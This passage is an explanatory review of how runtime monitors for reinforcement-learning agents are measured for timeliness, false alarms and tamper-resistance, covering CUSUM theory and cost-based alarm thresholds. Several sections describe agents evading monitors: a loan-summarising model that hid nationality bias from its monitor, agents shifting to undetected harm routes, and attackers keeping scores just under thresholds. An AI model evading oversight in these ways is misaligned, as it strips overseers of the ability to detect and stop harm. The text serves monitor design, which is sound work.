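# Measuring timeliness and tamper-resistance of runtime monitors for reinforcement-learning agents

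## What a runtime monitor does and what has to be measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one delivery. The agent's policy gives each action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

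A policy with a high expected return can still do harm in a particular episode. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light to save travel time. A few seconds' warning would let a person or another program stop the car. To provide such warnings, a runtime monitor scores the agent's behaviour, outputs or internal state during operation and can raise an alarm. Its value depends on whether it raises the alarm early enough, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it keeps working when the agent adapts to it or something corrupts its inputs. Most studies measure one or two of these. No study found so far measures all three for both designs compared here: monitors that read a network's internal activations and monitors that read a planner's output.

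### Score, threshold and response

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor for robots that computes a score s(τₜ) at each step t from everything the robot has observed and done so far. A higher score means a larger departure from a successful run. Given a threshold δ, the alarm time is the first t at which s(τₜ) > δ, or infinity if the score never exceeds δ.

An alarm can prevent harm only if it triggers a response, such as braking, a restart, a call to a human or a switch to a safer controller. *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping reinforcement-learning agents within safety rules, combines monitoring and response in one loop. When the agent proposes an action, the method uses a learned model of the environment to simulate a batch of futures that begin with that action and continue under a separate safe policy. The risk score is essentially the share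 of those futures that reach an unsafe state. If the score exceeds a threshold, the safe policy chooses the action instead.

The right alarm threshold depends on the response it triggers. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed the logs of a software-writing agent through a monitor that fires when the agent keeps cycling through the same states. A threshold of 0.957 caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms, which suits an automatic reset. Lowering the threshold to 0.750 caught 85.2% of failures but raised some false alarms, which the paper describes as acceptable for alerting a human.

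### Activations and simulated futures

Many policies are neural networks, which transform an observation through a series of layers. The numbers in each layer are called its activations. There is no description of what each activation represents, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict a property or future event, such as whether the agent is about to turn left. The simplest probe is linear and computes w·z + b from a vector of activations z. To build one, a researcher runs the agent, saves z at every step, labels each step with the property or event to be predicted, and fits w and b to the labels.

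Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe estimates how much of a task remains. For a successful run of length T, the training label at step t is 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 to 0. During operation, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the value expected at that step of an average successful run. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, the expected value at step 60 is 0.4. A probe reading of 0.7 then gives a score of 0.3, which suggests that the robot has fallen behind. Their robot learned from recorded demonstrations rather than reward, but the method needs only activations and labels, so it also applies to reinforcement-learning agents. It adds little computation because the policy already computes the activations.

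An explicit planner, which chooses actions by simulating possible futures in a model of the world, is easier to interpret. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known example, DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero turns the current observation into a hidden state, which becomes the root of a search tree. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring actions with a high estimated value, a high prior probability and few earlier visits. At the edge of the tree, a learned network computes the next hidden state and reward, the search adds them as a new node, and a second network estimates that node's value. The search then passes the estimate back up the path, updating the average value and visit count of every action on it. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, the agent favours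 the action with the most visits at the root.

A planner-output monitor reads the planned actions, states or route that this process produces. Chung and colleagues took MuZero's most-visited simulated sequence of states, actions and rewards, and trained a predictor to forecast the agent's next five actions from it. For an agent without a planner, they gave the predictor activations instead.

MuZero searches afresh at every step, so it may abandon the plan that looked best a moment earlier. Its simulated states also cannot be read directly. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that nothing in training requires a hidden state to match the true state of the environment. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into board positions and screen images. The decoded pictures grew less accurate the further ahead MuZero simulated,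 and in the Atari games they degraded markedly beyond five steps, which is as far as MuZero simulates during training. A monitor that relies on the simulated states therefore cannot count on a long warning just because the planner searches deep. Chung and colleagues avoided the decoding problem by giving their MuZero agent a world model that predicts states in their original form.

The division between opaque agents and planners is also not clear-cut. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to decode plans from an agent that has no explicit world model.

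### A worked timeline

Suppose a warehouse robot's wheel starts to slip at step 12. The monitor's score crosses its threshold at step 20, and without intervention the robot hits a shelf at step 30. The robot needs 6 steps to stop.

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | start of the problem to first alarm | 20 − 12 = 8 steps |
| Lead time | first alarm to harm | 30 − 20 = 10 steps |
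| Response time | time needed to stop or correct the agent | 6 steps |
| Time to spare | lead time minus response time | 10 − 6 = 4 steps |

An alarm helps only if its lead time exceeds the response time, so this alarm is useful only up to step 23. If stopping took 15 steps, the same alarm would come too late to help, however accurate it was, and even an instant alarm at step 12 would leave only 3 steps to spare.

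How early a warning must come depends on the response it is meant to allow. In a fusion reactor, limiting the damage from a disruption, a sudden loss of control over the plasma, requires only a short warning, while avoiding the disruption through a controlled shutdown requires a much longer one. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, account for this in their tests. They separate the predictor, which outputs a risk, from the alarm policy, which decides when that risk warrants a warning. They then set a deadline of 40 milliseconds before the disruption and score the predictor using only the information available by then. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, likewise find that the last point at which a robot's run can still recover depends on which responses are available.

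Published timing figures are hard to compare because studies measure from different points. *ReAP* (2026) expresses the alarm time as a fraction of the episode and averages it over all failed runs, counting a missed failure as 1. If the robot's episode ends with the crash, its alarm scores 20/30, or 0.67. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) subtracts the alarm time from the annotated start of the failure and divides by the episode's length. This gives (12 − 20)/30, or −0.27, which is negative because the alarm came after the failure began. Neither figure measures the 4 steps the operator had to spare. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026), a study of industrial equipment, does measure the time from the first valid alarm to the failure, but it counts the failure as missed unless the alarm stays on throughout.

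Timeliness measurements should also include processing time. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) count information as available to a monitor only if it is ready when the monitor makes its decision. If the robot's camera records the slipping wheel at step 18 and the analysis finishes at step 20, the evidence counts as available from step 20.

### False alarms and summary scores

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless units, such as steps or episodes, on which the monitor raises an alarm, so it depends heavily on the unit chosen. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure it per episode, as the probability that the alarm sounds at any point in a run that succeeds. Koshizuka and Yaguchi count false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation. If errors are independent, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps has a 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% chance of at least one false alarm in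 a harmless 30-step episode. A false alarm can trigger an unnecessary intervention, which may disrupt a run that would have succeeded.

Some papers instead report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which can make a monitor look better than it is when failures are common. The monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* had a precision of 86.4% at its looser threshold, but the paper reports a lift of only 1.02 for the full version of the monitor on the same agent. Lift is normally precision divided by the share of all runs that fail. If the paper uses that definition, about 84% of the runs failed, and the monitor at its looser threshold would have raised an alarm on roughly 70% of the successful runs.

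AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two failed episodes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two successful ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Balanced accuracy needs a threshold because it is the mean of the detection rate on failures and the no-alarm rate on successes. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor catches both failures and raises no alarm on one of the two successes, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.45, it misses one failure and still raises a false alarm on one success, so its balanced accuracy drops to 0.5.

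Neither measure contains a lead time, which is one reason why a good AUROC can hide a poor alarm.

### Unfamiliar situations, failures and misconduct

Papers on monitoring often treat three different targets as one. The first is a situation unlike those the agent met in training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests monitors for this target on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. It introduces a fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, at step 166 of an episode of up to 500 steps. Because the fault starts at a known step, the benchmark can measure how long each monitor takes to detect it.

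However, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor's real job is to catch a network's errors before they spread through the larger system, and that detecting unusual inputs is a separate task. A survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), likewise notes that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are unsafe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that some failures come from faults that are not detectable from the input. These three works deal with networks that classify or perceive, but the distinction also applies to agents, since an agent can cope with a strange room or drop a cup in a familiar one.

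The second target is a coming task failure. Whether the robot failed is usually clear, because it either finishes the job within the time limit or does not, but when the failure began is a matter of judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the starting step by hand, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used the language model GPT-5.2 to annotate it, so any detection delay computed from such labels depends on the annotator's judgement. A task failure may also cause no harm, for example when the robot runs out of time.

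Deliberate misconduct is the hardest of the three to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) concentrates on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes and a language model's unintended fabrications. The paper discusses a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to evade the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned the concealment or acquired a habit, and Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow. Determining which it was would take further experiments, such as changing what the model believes and observing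 whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

That model did well at the task its reward defined, on applications like those it was trained on, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs or task failure would have had nothing to detect. There is also no obvious starting point, like "step 12", from which to measure a delay.

### Tamper-resistance and the fixed agent

Monitors that an adversary cannot disable are a long-standing requirement in computer security. A control in the catalogue of the US standards agency NIST, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, calls for a "reference monitor" that enforces access rules and is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis". For a monitor that estimates risk from noisy signals, it is more useful to measure tamper-resistance by degree. Here it means how much of the monitor's detection rate, at a fixed false-alarm rate, remains when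 the agent adapts or the monitor's inputs are interfered with. If a monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of harmless episodes detects 90% of harmful ones before the agent adapts and 45% afterwards, half of its detection rate remains. The false-alarm rate has to stay fixed because lowering the threshold could otherwise recover the lost detections by raising more false alarms.

An adaptive agent is one whose behaviour or internal state changes in response to monitoring. The change can come from training, when each alarm lowers the reward, or from the agent's own choice, if it can tell that it is being monitored. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before such training poorly predicts how well it works during training.

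Interference corrupts what the monitor receives but leaves the monitor itself intact. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes an AI system manipulating several measurements to make a bad result look good. An outsider could also interfere by altering the copy of the activations that reaches a probe, or by withholding part of a planner's output. Some tests assume such interference cannot happen. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), attackers may influence what an agent reads, thinks and does, but cannot delete or change the recorded events.

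Most tests exclude adaptation too. Chung and colleagues assume a trained policy that no longer changes, and Mittag and colleagues use one saved copy of their agent for every run. Such a test estimates P(alarm | harm, π), where π is the fixed policy. Once the agent adapts, it has a new policy π′ that depends on the monitor, and we need to know P(alarm | harm, π′) instead. Running more episodes with π makes the original estimate more precise but doesn't tell us this new probability.

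A monitor might detect every case in which an agent causes harm by route A and none in which it causes harm by route B. If 95% of the harmful episodes in the test follow route A, the monitor's detection rate is 95%. Training that penalises alarms then pushes the agent towards B, and the rate can fall to zero without any change to the monitor. The original test also gave the monitor complete and accurate records, so it doesn't measure how the monitor would perform if someone altered them.

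## The mathematics of early warnings and false alarms

A monitor that waits for more evidence raises fewer false alarms, but its correct alarms come later. Statisticians study this trade-off under the name quickest change detection. A program receives observations X₁, X₂, … one at a time. They follow a probability distribution f₀ up to some unknown step, and a different distribution f₁ afterwards. The program has to report the change soon after it happens while raising few false alarms. For a runtime monitor, the observations could be its readings at each step, with f₀ describing normal operation and f₁ describing operation once a problem has started.

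This theory covers detection delay and false alarms. Adaptation needs a different measure, which researchers in industrial-control security proposed in 2016.

### Page's cumulative-sum rule

The oldest approach, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation with a threshold and ignores all earlier ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that this is the best way to catch a change at the very step it occurs, but that it throws away the evidence in past observations. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding that evidence up. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out his cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which works as follows:

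1. Start with a total of W₀ = 0.
2. At step n, compute Zₙ = ln[f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)]. This is positive if the observation is more likely after the change than before it.
3. Add Zₙ to the total, but replace a negative total with zero: Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ).
4. Raise an alarm the first time Wₙ reaches a threshold a.

Suppose a monitor labels every step of a robot's run "normal" or "odd". It labels 10% of steps odd when the robot is working properly and 50% once a wheel starts to slip. The monitor keeps a running total, adding ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for each odd step and ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for each normal one, and resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. If a working robot produces the sequence normal, odd, normal, normal, normal, the total runs 0, 1.61, 1.02, 0.43, 0, returning to zero three steps after the odd one. Once the wheel slips, the total climbs by an average of 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5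 × 0.59 = 0.51 per step. Without the reset, a long period of proper operation would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a real problem would first have to cancel.

The average climb after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, written I here. It measures how much information each observation gives about the change. With natural logarithms, I is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds that the change has happened by e, about 2.7.

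### The shortest possible delay

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a signal whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a shift too small to see by eye among random fluctuations ten times as large. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change after 60 steps. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it produces a false alarm at step 112.

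Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good this trade-off can be. He measured false alarms by γ, the average number of steps before a false alarm when no change ever occurs. For delay he took the expected delay in the worst case, over every possible time of the change and every possible history before it. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

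delay ≈ ln γ / I,

and CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's measure for every γ, provided that the threshold gives exactly that average time to a false alarm.

The easier half of Lorden's proof uses a test that starts at one particular step, adds up the values of Z without resetting, and raises an alarm if the sum ever reaches ln γ. If nothing has changed, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most 1/γ. If the change has already happened, the sum climbs by I per step on average and needs about ln γ / I steps to reach the threshold. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new copy of this test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any copy does. Lorden proved that CUSUM runs for at least γ steps on average before a false alarm, and that it detects a change at least as fast on average as the single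 test. The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule can beat this delay by more than a vanishing fraction.

With one false alarm per 10,000 steps and 0.5 nats of information per step, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.5, or about 18 steps. Halving the information to 0.25 nats per step doubles the delay to about 37 steps.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay at 1 nat per step | Delay at 0.5 nats | Delay at 0.25 nats |
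|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5 steps | 9 steps | 18 steps |
| 10,000 steps | 9 steps | 18 steps | 37 steps |
| 1,000,000 steps | 14 steps | 28 steps | 55 steps |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer costs only 9 more steps at 0.5 nats per step. A poor signal is much more expensive.

The warehouse robot's wheel slips at step 12, and an alarm is useful only if it comes by step 23, at most 11 steps later. A monitor that gains 0.5 nats per step and raises one false alarm per 10,000 steps would alarm around step 30, just as the robot crashes. Cutting its average delay to 11 steps means accepting ln γ ≈ 5.5, or a false alarm about every 245 steps. Alternatively, the operator could keep the rate at one false alarm per 10,000 steps by finding a signal that provides 0.84 nats per step. These figures are rough because the formula is most accurate when false alarms are very rare. Even with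 an average delay of 11 steps, many alarms would still come too late.

### Assumptions that fail for learned agents

Page's rule requires f₀ and f₁. An operator can estimate f₀ from harmless runs, but rarely knows in advance what a learned agent's failure will look like. One remedy is to consider a family of possible distributions after the change and use whichever fits the recent data best. Xie and colleagues note that, except in special cases, the monitor can then no longer update a single running total, so the computation grows. The delay also depends on which change occurs, because some changes are easier to tell from normal operation.

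The basic theory also treats observations as independent, but an agent's next observation depends on its current state and action. The delay formula can still hold if the monitor calculates how likely each observation is given all the previous ones, and if the average information per step converges to a constant. That average may not have time to converge when an agent moves between very different situations in a short episode.

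*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on noise that is correlated across steps, much as dust on a robot's camera causes the same error step after step. Earlier benchmarks mostly used disturbances with no such pattern. Leading detectors that rely on prediction errors failed to identify the correlated noise. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, computes statistics from a stretch of observations, such as how strongly each value resembles earlier ones, and scores how unusual those statistics are. Feeding the scores into a CUSUM rule significantly reduced the number of steps to detection. So accumulating evidence can help a monitor for reinforcement learning even where the textbook guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

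CUSUM is also of little use when the harm is a single action. If an agent deletes a database in one step, the monitor gets no observations between the start of the problem and the harm. It needs evidence from before the action, such as the planned action or the activations that precede it.

The theory fails most seriously when the agent adapts to the monitor. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) points out that Lorden's worst-case delay suits problems in which whatever causes the change takes the observations into account. This measure therefore covers an agent that waits until the monitor is furthest from raising an alarm. But the measure still takes f₁ as given, and an adaptive agent can also change the observations its misconduct produces. If the agent cuts the information I from 0.5 to 0.05 nats per step, the delay at one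 false alarm per 10,000 steps rises from 18 steps to 184. If misconduct produces the same observations as normal operation, I is zero and no rule can detect it.

### When an alarm is worth raising

The delay formula does not determine how many false alarms are acceptable. The operator can decide this by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed or late ones. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule for any decision between two options.

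Let p be the probability that harm is coming, given everything the monitor has observed. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, and let B be the loss that an alarm would avert if harm is coming. Compared with doing nothing, an alarm gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Its expected benefit is

pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive when p > C/(B + C).

If an unnecessary stop wastes 1 minute of work and a timely stop saves 99, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(99 + 1), or 1%. The alarm will usually be false, but raising it is still the right decision. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

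B is the difference between the loss without an alarm and the loss with one, so both losses must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a baseline error in the cost table of a well-known dataset on bank loans. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake with a monitor is to count the downtime from false stops but not from correct ones. If a crash causes 100 minutes of downtime and every stop causes 1, B is 99.

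B also depends on timing. It falls to zero once the lead time no longer exceeds the response time, and the threshold becomes C/(0 + C) = 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the alarm is not worth raising, however high the monitor's probability estimate is. For the warehouse robot, the threshold is 1% up to step 23 and 100% from step 24. If the time left is uncertain, B is multiplied by the probability that there is enough. With a 10% chance of stopping in time, B is 9.9 minutes and the threshold rises to about 9%. If a late response still helps, as when braking softens a crash, B falls gradually rather than all at once.

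Xie and colleagues describe how to combine this kind of threshold with evidence that arrives over time. If the operator knows how often problems start, the monitor can use Bayes' rule after every observation to update the probability that one has already started. Albert Shiryaev proved that, when a problem is equally likely to start at any step, raising an alarm once this probability crosses a fixed threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. But his rule has no deadline, so it doesn't account for when B drops to zero.

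### Rare harm and mostly false alarms

Suppose harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful episodes and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 episodes, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(harm | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018.

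Detecting more of the harmful episodes barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the monitor caught every harmful episode, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. To make half of the alarms correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector catches every intrusion but also raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are correct.

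An alarm may be worth having even if most of its warnings are false. In the example with a 1% threshold, a 1.8% chance of harm is enough to justify a stop. The 90 correct alarms save 8,910 minutes and the 4,995 false ones lose 4,995, for a net gain of 3,915 minutes. This calculation assumes that something responds to every alarm. Research on power stations and other industrial plants, which Axelsson drew on, suggests that most human operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If they ignore it, the alarm prevents no harm and B is zero again. An automatic stop doesn't depend on an operator's trust, so it can still be useful at a false-alarm rate that would lead people to ignore the alarm.

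Base rates also affect how to read a probe's output. Researchers often train classifiers on data in which rare cases are much more common than in real operation. Elkan shows how to correct for this, and the correction is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose half of the training episodes were harmful and the probe gives a new episode a 90% probability of harm, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 real episodes is harmful, the correct odds are 9 × 1/999, a probability of about 0.9%. With the threshold at 1%, the monitor should not raise an alarm. The correction assumes that harmful episodes look the same in training and in operation, and that harmless ones do too. An adaptive agent can violate this assumption and make the correction wrong.

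### How false alarms accumulate

Small false-alarm rates per step add up over an episode, as in the earlier 30-step example. If each harmless step has a false-alarm probability of p, the chance of no alarm over n independent steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If false alarms are independent across steps, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step has a 23% chance of raising at least one over 5 steps, 40% over 10 and 64% over 20. To keep that chance at 5% for a 10-step episode, the per-step rate would have to be about 0.5%.

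Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that real steps are not independent, so the false-alarm rate per episode could be anywhere from p to np (or 1, if np exceeds 1). With a 5% rate per step and 10 steps, the rate per episode stays at 5% if the same episodes set off the alarm at every step, perhaps because something harmless in the room triggers the monitor throughout. It reaches 50% if no two false alarms fall in the same episode. Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate and AUROC per step can therefore place very different burdens on an operator, and more data on individual steps won't show which is better.

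Differences in episode length can make a useless monitor look good. If successful episodes last 10 steps and failed ones last 20, a monitor that alarms at random on 5% of steps will raise an alarm in 64% of failed episodes and 40% of successful ones. Tests on recorded episodes therefore need to check how well episode length alone predicts failure.

When CUSUM's threshold is high, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so the chance of a false alarm within m steps is about 1 − e^(−m/γ), where γ is the average number of steps to a false alarm. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, about 0.3% of harmless 30-step episodes would have a false alarm. Warning of the warehouse robot's crash in time would take a setting that gives a false alarm every 245 steps, which would interrupt about 12% of these harmless episodes.

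### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Measuring the false-alarm rate per episode directly is safer. The highest score in each harmless episode determines whether that episode sets off an alarm, so the threshold should be set from these scores. The strictest choice is the highest score across all m harmless episodes.

How large does m have to be? Suppose the operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most α. If a threshold has a true rate above α, each harmless episode has less than a 1 − α chance of staying below it, and the chance that all m do so is less than (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%, which gives

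m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

If a monitor raises no false alarms in 59 independent harmless episodes, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 such episodes. In the earlier example, half of the alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, and showing that the rate is below that takes about 3,300.

With only 59 episodes, a single unusual one can set the threshold so high that the monitor misses most harmful episodes. Setting the threshold at the second-highest value instead requires 93 episodes for the same guarantee. Neither choice guarantees that the monitor detects anything, because the calculation uses no harmful episodes.

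Gao, who applies the formula to four benchmarks for language models and agents, stresses that the calibration cases must be independent and must come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will score in operation. Ten attempts at the same task therefore do not count as ten cases. A new version of the agent can break the second condition even if it has no tendency to evade the monitor, since retraining may shift the scores of harmless episodes too.

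### Measuring an adversary that never triggers the alarm

Evaluating a monitor against an adaptive adversary requires a measure that doesn't depend on the detection rate. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) developed one using a room-sized water-treatment plant. The paper's monitor predicted each sensor reading from a model of the plant and used a form of CUSUM to add up the differences between predictions and readings. In an initial test, the monitor caught every attack.

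The researchers then assumed a stronger attacker who controls a sensor or a pump and knows the model, the scoring rule and the threshold. At every step, this attacker does as much damage as possible while keeping the score just below the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker adjusts to stay below the new one. The detection rate is therefore zero for every monitor at every threshold, so neither AUROC nor the share of the original detection rate that remains can show which monitor is better.

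Urbina and colleagues instead ask how much damage the attacker can do without setting off an alarm. For each threshold they calculate two numbers:

- They run the plant normally and divide the running time by the number of false alarms. This gives the average time between false alarms.
- They find the worst attack that stays undetected and record how far it moves a chosen quantity, such as the water's acidity, per unit of time.

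Plotting undetected damage against the frequency of false alarms gives a curve for each monitor. If one curve lies below another, its monitor allows less undetected damage for the same frequency of false alarms.

The curves showed that monitors did clearly better when they accumulated evidence. Suppose a monitor alarms whenever a single reading is more than 0.5 units from its prediction. An attacker can shift every reading by 0.5 units without setting off the alarm, for a total of 10 units over 20 steps. A CUSUM monitor might subtract an allowance of 0.1 units from each difference, add up the rest and alarm when the sum exceeds 2. The attacker is then limited to 0.1 units per step plus 2 units overall, for a total of 4 units over 20 steps. In the plant, when the monitor looked at one reading at a time, attacks on a water tank's level sensor could make the tank overflow undetected unless the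 operator accepted many false alarms. The CUSUM monitor prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

A better model of the plant also helped. Water below pH 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes. With the most detailed model, an undetected attacker needed more than 5 minutes to push the pH that low, compared with less than 3 minutes for two simpler models. An independent inspection every four minutes might therefore come in time with the detailed model, but not with the others. The measure is useful for planning a response even though the alarm never sounds.

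To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep the readings physically plausible for the plant, which limits the damage. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator, because the attacker can then make the sensors report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant into any state.

No physical law ties a learned agent's activations to the consequences of its actions, so training could change the activations that a probe reads while leaving the harmful behaviour intact. A planner-output monitor is more promising if it compares the states the planner predicted with the states that follow, as measured by sensors the agent can't influence. If the monitor reads only the plan, the agent can evade it by departing from that plan.

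The worst undetected attack is also harder to find with a learned agent. Urbina and colleagues could calculate the most damaging false reading at each step from their model and scoring rule. With a learned agent, researchers would have to search for the worst attack, for example by training the agent to cause harm without triggering the alarm, and repeat the training at each threshold. They could then plot the greatest undetected harm per episode against the average number of harmless episodes between false alarms. If the training missed a more effective way to evade the monitor, the curve would understate the harm an agent could cause undetected.

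## Tests on simulated and recorded episodes

A tester has to know when the problem began to measure detection delay, and when the harm occurred to measure lead time. In a simulator this is easy, because the tester can cause the problem at a chosen step. With recordings of robots at work, someone has to judge when each failure began or accept a substitute for that time.

The studies in this section measure timing and false alarms for agents that do not react to the monitor, so they provide no evidence on how agents adapt to one. On a common measure of accuracy, a clock that uses no information about the robot can score higher than a published monitor, which affects how to read many of these studies.

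### Faults injected at a known step

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues' spacecraft-landing benchmark, the fault starts at step 166. If a monitor first alarms at step 180, its detection delay is 14 steps. If it alarms at step 150, the alarm is false. In a recording of an ordinary failure, an alarm at step 150 would be ambiguous, since the monitor might have detected an early sign of trouble that the person labelling the recording missed. A known start also lets testers compare faulty and fault-free episodes at the same step, so that differences in episode length don't inflate a monitor's score.

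Earlier work on reinforcement-learning agents timed alarms relative to either a disturbance or the harm. Nasvytis and colleagues counted the steps their detector, DEXTER, took to detect a disturbance. SMARLA, a 2023 monitor by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, could predict about halfway through an episode whether it would end in a safety violation. SMARLA's measure is closer to a lead time because it refers to the harm itself, but whether half an episode is long enough depends on the response.

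An injected fault is a poor model of harm that the agent itself causes. The fault comes from outside and changes what the agent observes, or what its actions do, at a step unrelated to the agent's decisions. A self-driving car that runs a red light to save time has working sensors and sees an ordinary street, so a monitor that catches every injected fault may detect nothing unusual. If the policy always runs red lights on empty roads, there is also no step at which the problem starts.

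Even for faults, a short delay does not guarantee a useful warning, because the spacecraft may crash before the alarm or land safely despite the fault.

### Monitors for robots that learned by imitation

Much of the recent evidence on timing comes from recordings of simulated and real robot arms. The arms' policies mostly learned by imitating demonstrations, not through reinforcement learning. Many are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Researchers often test OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, none of which has an explicit planner. π₀ and π₀.₅ produce a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk, without simulating its outcome.

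These robots fail through clumsiness rather than by exploiting a reward. In examples from *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, one robot fails to grasp a can of soup and stops moving, and another gets stuck after putting down a mug and drifts away without closing the microwave. Both runs count as failures, but neither contains a sudden harmful event that could be used to measure lead time.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a monitor called FIPER that needs no examples of failure. It looks for two warning signs:

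- **Unfamiliar observations.** FIPER passes the policy's internal encoding of each observation through two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on successful runs. The trained network makes larger errors on observations unlike those it practised on, so its error serves as a novelty score.
- **Uncertain actions.** FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation and measures their entropy, which is high when the samples scatter widely and low when they fall into a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading here. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different sets of actions, both of which work.

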